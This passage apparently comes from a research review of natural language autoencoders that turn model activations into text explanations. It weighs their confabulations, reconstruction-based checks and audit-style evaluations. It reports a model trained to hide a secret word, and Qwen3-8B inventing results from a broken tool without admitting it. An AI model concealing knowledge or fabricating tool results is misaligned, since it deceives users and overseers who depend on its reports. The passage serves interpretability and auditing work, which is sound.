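A confabulation is a specific false claim in an explanation. To study confabulations, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran the Opus 4.6 NLA on ordinary texts and had Claude Haiku 4.5 pick out the claims that someone could check against the text. Claims about a text's theme were right more often than claims about named people or exact quotations. Most false claims were at least related to the text. For example, one explanation of a text about Korean historical records named a particular chronicle that the text did not mention.

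Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore read explanations for their themes and trust a claim more if it recurs in the explanations of neighbouring tokens. When they compared explanations for the last ten tokens of each text, recurring claims were more likely to be true. This rule of thumb is useful, but the verbalizer's systematic mistakes would also recur.

They then tested whether the reconstructor could help identify false claims. They deleted one claim at a time from an explanation and measured how much the reconstruction error rose. Deleting true claims raised the error more than deleting false ones, and deleting false claims related to the text raised it more than deleting unrelated false ones. Both patterns were noisy, so the reconstructor is only a weak check on any single claim.

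Šekrst and Geld argue that the reconstructor responds to closeness rather than truth. A claim helps if its wording points to the right region of the activation space, and true claims about the text are on average the closest. If the score measured truth, a false claim would gain nothing from being on the right topic. They add that a reward that favoured true claims should have made false ones rarer during training, but their rate stayed flat. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge this puzzle but conclude only that the flat rate makes it less likely that reinforcement learning directly encourages confabulation.

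All these checks concern claims about the input. An explanation may also contain claims about the model, for example that it suspects a trick, and nobody can check these against the text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found strong agreement between explanations and the latents of sparse autoencoders, which is some independent support. But the explanations were often more specific than the broad concepts the latents represent, so the agreement can't confirm the details.

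### Identifying an activation without explaining it

Chalnev's descriptions nearly always identified the right activation, yet simple probes were better at classifying the same activations. Šekrst and Geld give a general reason why such a gap can arise. Their example is an explanation with two parts: the activation responds to words such as "sorry", and it represents the model's decision to break bad news gently. The first part identifies the activation and may be all the reconstructor needs. The second part is the actual explanation. If it doesn't affect the reconstruction, the verbalizer could replace it with a claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class and receive the same reward. If it does affect the reconstruction, the reward depends on how the words change the reconstructed activation, not on whether they are true.

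The steering experiments seem to answer this objection, because changing "reward" to "penalty" in an explanation changed the numbers Opus 4.6 chose. Šekrst and Geld reply that the edit shows only that the word picks out a region of the activation space. The evidence for what the activation does there came from steering the model and watching its output, not from the reconstruction score.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues don't treat reconstruction as proof either, and test their hypotheses with other methods. Šekrst and Geld accept that this is sound for ordinary behaviour, but object that it fails where the tool matters most. The audit of Haiku 3.5 had a known answer to check against, which a model in real use lacks. The objection is strong for claims about what a model believes but weaker for claims about causes, which anyone with access to the model can test with a steering experiment without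 knowing the answer beforehand.

Denamganaï used the released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B to test the distinction between identifying and explaining. The experiment covered 40 conversations and compared the NLA's explanation of each with other candidate texts. The reconstructor turned each text into an activation, and the text whose activation was closest to the real one won. The original explanation won all 320 comparisons with explanations of other conversations. Denamganaï then had a language model change a single claim in the original, for instance by replacing "trademark" with "copyright". The original won only 60.2 per cent of comparisons with these altered versions, and the margin of error (47 to 73 per cent) includes the 50 per cent expected by chance.

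The altered explanations identified the right activation among 40 almost exactly as often as the originals did, so the edits had not turned them into nonsense. The edits also changed the rebuilt activation very little, and the reconstructor was more sensitive to wording than to facts. On average, changing one claim increased the error by 0.06 degrees, while light rewording that kept every claim intact increased it by 1.78 degrees.

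However, Denamganaï's test assumes that the original explanation is true, and NLA explanations contain many false claims. If the conversation was about patents, "trademark" and "copyright" are both wrong, and there is no reason to expect the original to win. Suppose only a quarter of the altered claims were true before they were altered, and the original won half of the other comparisons. The original would then have to win about 91 per cent of the comparisons in which its claim was true to reach 60.2 per cent overall. The experiment may therefore greatly underestimate how well the reconstructor distinguishes true claims from false ones. A better test would first check each original claim against the conversation and keep only the true ones.

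### Evaluations modelled on audits

Bazzani and Mossing measured whether explanations help with the kind of work auditors do. For each version of the method, they trained NLAs for Qwen3-8B three times, with 500 rounds of GRPO each time.

One group of evaluations tested whether an NLA can bring out knowledge that the target model has but doesn't report when asked. The questions were about the age of a blog's author, when a book was written (between 1700 and 1920), and the native language of a student writing in English. Bazzani and Mossing removed documents that gave the answer away. They then asked Qwen3-8B each question in 32 phrasings, once with the document and once with only NLA explanations of a few activations from it. For almost every phrasing, Qwen3-8B was more accurate with the explanations.

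This is good evidence that explanations can be more useful than the text to the same reader. It is less clear that the knowledge could not be obtained without an NLA, because Claude Opus 4.8 was much more accurate than Qwen3-8B when it just read the documents. The verbalizer had also learned to describe texts from another Claude model's summaries, which may have taught it to notice such features.

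Another evaluation tested whether an explanation shows why the model made a mistake. Qwen3-8B received 30 multiple-choice questions in which a black square marked the correct option, followed by one in which the square marked a wrong option. Sometimes it chose the marked option but answered correctly without the square, so the square had misled it. In other cases it gave the same wrong answer with or without the square. A language model had to distinguish the two kinds of mistake using the NLA's explanation at the last square. Reading the questions isn't enough, because the kind of mistake depends on what Qwen3-8B would have answered without the square.

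In the last of the auditing evaluations, Qwen3-8B had to use a broken tool to look up a fact or check a status, and Bazzani and Mossing kept the cases where it made up a result without admitting it. Some explanations contained phrases such as "mock license records", which suggest that the model represented its answer as fake. The same test flagged only about 1 per cent of explanations for honest transcripts. The results varied too much between training runs to compare versions of the NLA.

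### Scores that fall while the reward rises

Scores on every evaluation rose sharply in the first 100 rounds of training. After that, the reconstruction reward kept rising, but the scores for historical period and mathematics declined, and those for misleading hints and the age of blog authors stayed flat. In the mathematics test, Qwen3-8B had to answer a problem without writing out any steps. An explanation passed if it mentioned a plausible technique, such as "using Vieta's formula".

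Bazzani and Mossing suggest three possible reasons why useful information might not appear in explanations:

- The activation may not contain it.
- The activation may contain it, but mentioning it may do little for reconstruction.
- Mentioning it may help reconstruction, but the verbalizer may not have learned to do so yet.

They think the first reason may apply to misleading hints and authors' ages, since neither longer training nor changes to the method helped. Even Opus 4.8 was much worse at judging an author's age from the text than at judging the period or native language. For hints, they cite *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen et al., 2026), which reported that several tools based on activations, including NLAs, were no better than the transcript alone for predicting whether an edit to a prompt would change a model's behaviour.

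That finding seriously limits NLAs as explanations, because predicting the effect of a change is the basic test of simulatability. Bazzani and Mossing offer a more charitable reading, that an activation records the model's state on one prompt and may contain little about what the model would do on another. If so, the explanations may already include all the relevant information in the activation, and a better reward could not add more.

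The second reason fits mathematics and historical period best. The explanations were more informative on these subjects after 100 rounds than after 500, so the activations must have contained at least some of the information. Because explanations were limited to 150 tokens, a phrase about Vieta's formula takes space from phrases that do more to rebuild the activation, such as a quotation of the last few words. Part of the decline in mathematics could have a less worrying cause. The test accepted any plausible technique, whether or not Qwen3-8B had used it, so the verbalizer could have been making fewer lucky guesses.

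The third reason may apply to two other tests, whose scores kept improving for most of the training. In one, the NLA had to reveal a secret word that the target model had learned to hide. In the other, it had to mention a concept that the experimenters had added to the activations. More training would probably improve these scores, even though it lowers scores on other tests. A developer who stops training when the FVE levels off may therefore get an NLA that is worse for some audits than an earlier version.

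### Giving the verbalizer more to read

Bazzani and Mossing first changed what the verbalizer receives. Their baseline used only layer 24 of Qwen3-8B. For six models trained to hide a secret word, the word appeared more reliably in explanations of earlier layers, so the researchers gave the verbalizer activations from 28 layers at once, while the reconstructor still rebuilt only layer 24. This helped with the six secret words and did little or no harm elsewhere. Adding a weighted combination of activations from earlier tokens improved the score for historical period.

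They also trained a version that reads the average of up to 256 neighbouring activations, so covering a long transcript takes less compute. Whether averaging works depends on what the auditor is looking for. The secret word appeared mostly at the start of the model's reply, so averaging over more tokens diluted it. Signs of an invented answer appeared throughout the invented passage, and averaging made them easier to detect until the window became longer than the passage.

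These changes give the verbalizer more information but do not change the reward. Information from the extra layers and tokens increases the reward only if it helps to rebuild layer 24.

### Rewards for accuracy

To reduce confabulation, Bazzani and Mossing added a second reward. Opus 4.8 scored the accuracy of each explanation from 1 to 9, given the text before the activation and four continuations of that text. They scaled this reward to account for about half the variation in the total reward, and used it only for 50 extra rounds at the end of training. The share of accurate claims rose substantially. The NLA became less sensitive to concepts added to its activations, but its other scores did not fall noticeably.

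Training with the accuracy reward throughout taught the verbalizer to avoid errors by being vague. For a text about a Korean language event at Cornell, the ordinary NLA wrongly mentioned Berkeley and Loyola, while the NLA trained with the accuracy reward described an "academic event or presentation announcement" and a "likely university setting". This description has fewer errors but is less informative, even though Opus 4.8 was instructed to give almost no credit for vague statements.

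This reward also can't make claims about the model's own thinking more reliable. Opus 4.8 is instructed to neither reward nor penalize claims about the model's inner state, because it can't check them. An NLA could therefore become more accurate about the text while its claims about beliefs and plans remained as doubtful as before. Readers might then trust those claims more than they should.

In *Faithful Activation Verbalization*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) reconstructed text instead of activations. Their model, AVPO, is meant to write out the original text from a single activation. A second model, given only this output, answers questions about the original. AVPO is trained with DPO to produce outputs that lead to correct answers about the gist and the details, and that contain the right names and numbers. It beat the best of the five methods they compared it with by up to 17.1 percentage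 points on gist and 9.3 on details, although their main comparison did not include an NLA.

The new reward made outputs more repetitive. In the version with the 17.1-point gain, 37 per cent of outputs consisted largely of repeated phrases, compared with 1.5 per cent before DPO. AVPO is designed to recover the input, which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues regard as a failure in an NLA. Its output is therefore easy to check, but a perfect copy of the input would not reveal anything the model had concluded from it.

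Denamganaï proposes rewarding explanations that distinguish true accounts from similar false ones. Training would need true accounts of the model's internal state, which researchers could get by creating the state themselves. For example, they could add a direction for a personality trait to the activations while leaving the transcript unchanged. Anyone who read only the transcript would have to guess whether the trait was present, so if an NLA's explanations identified it more accurately than guessing, that information would have to come from the activations.

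Šekrst and Geld suggest testing individual claims with the reconstructor. A researcher edits one claim about what an activation does and checks whether the rebuilt activation changes. If it doesn't, the reconstruction score provides no support for that claim. If it does, the researcher steers the target model with the difference between the two rebuilt activations and checks whether the model's behaviour changes as it should if the claim is true. Šekrst and Geld would separate claims that identify an activation from claims about what it does, and mark claims of the second kind as hypotheses until they pass such a test.
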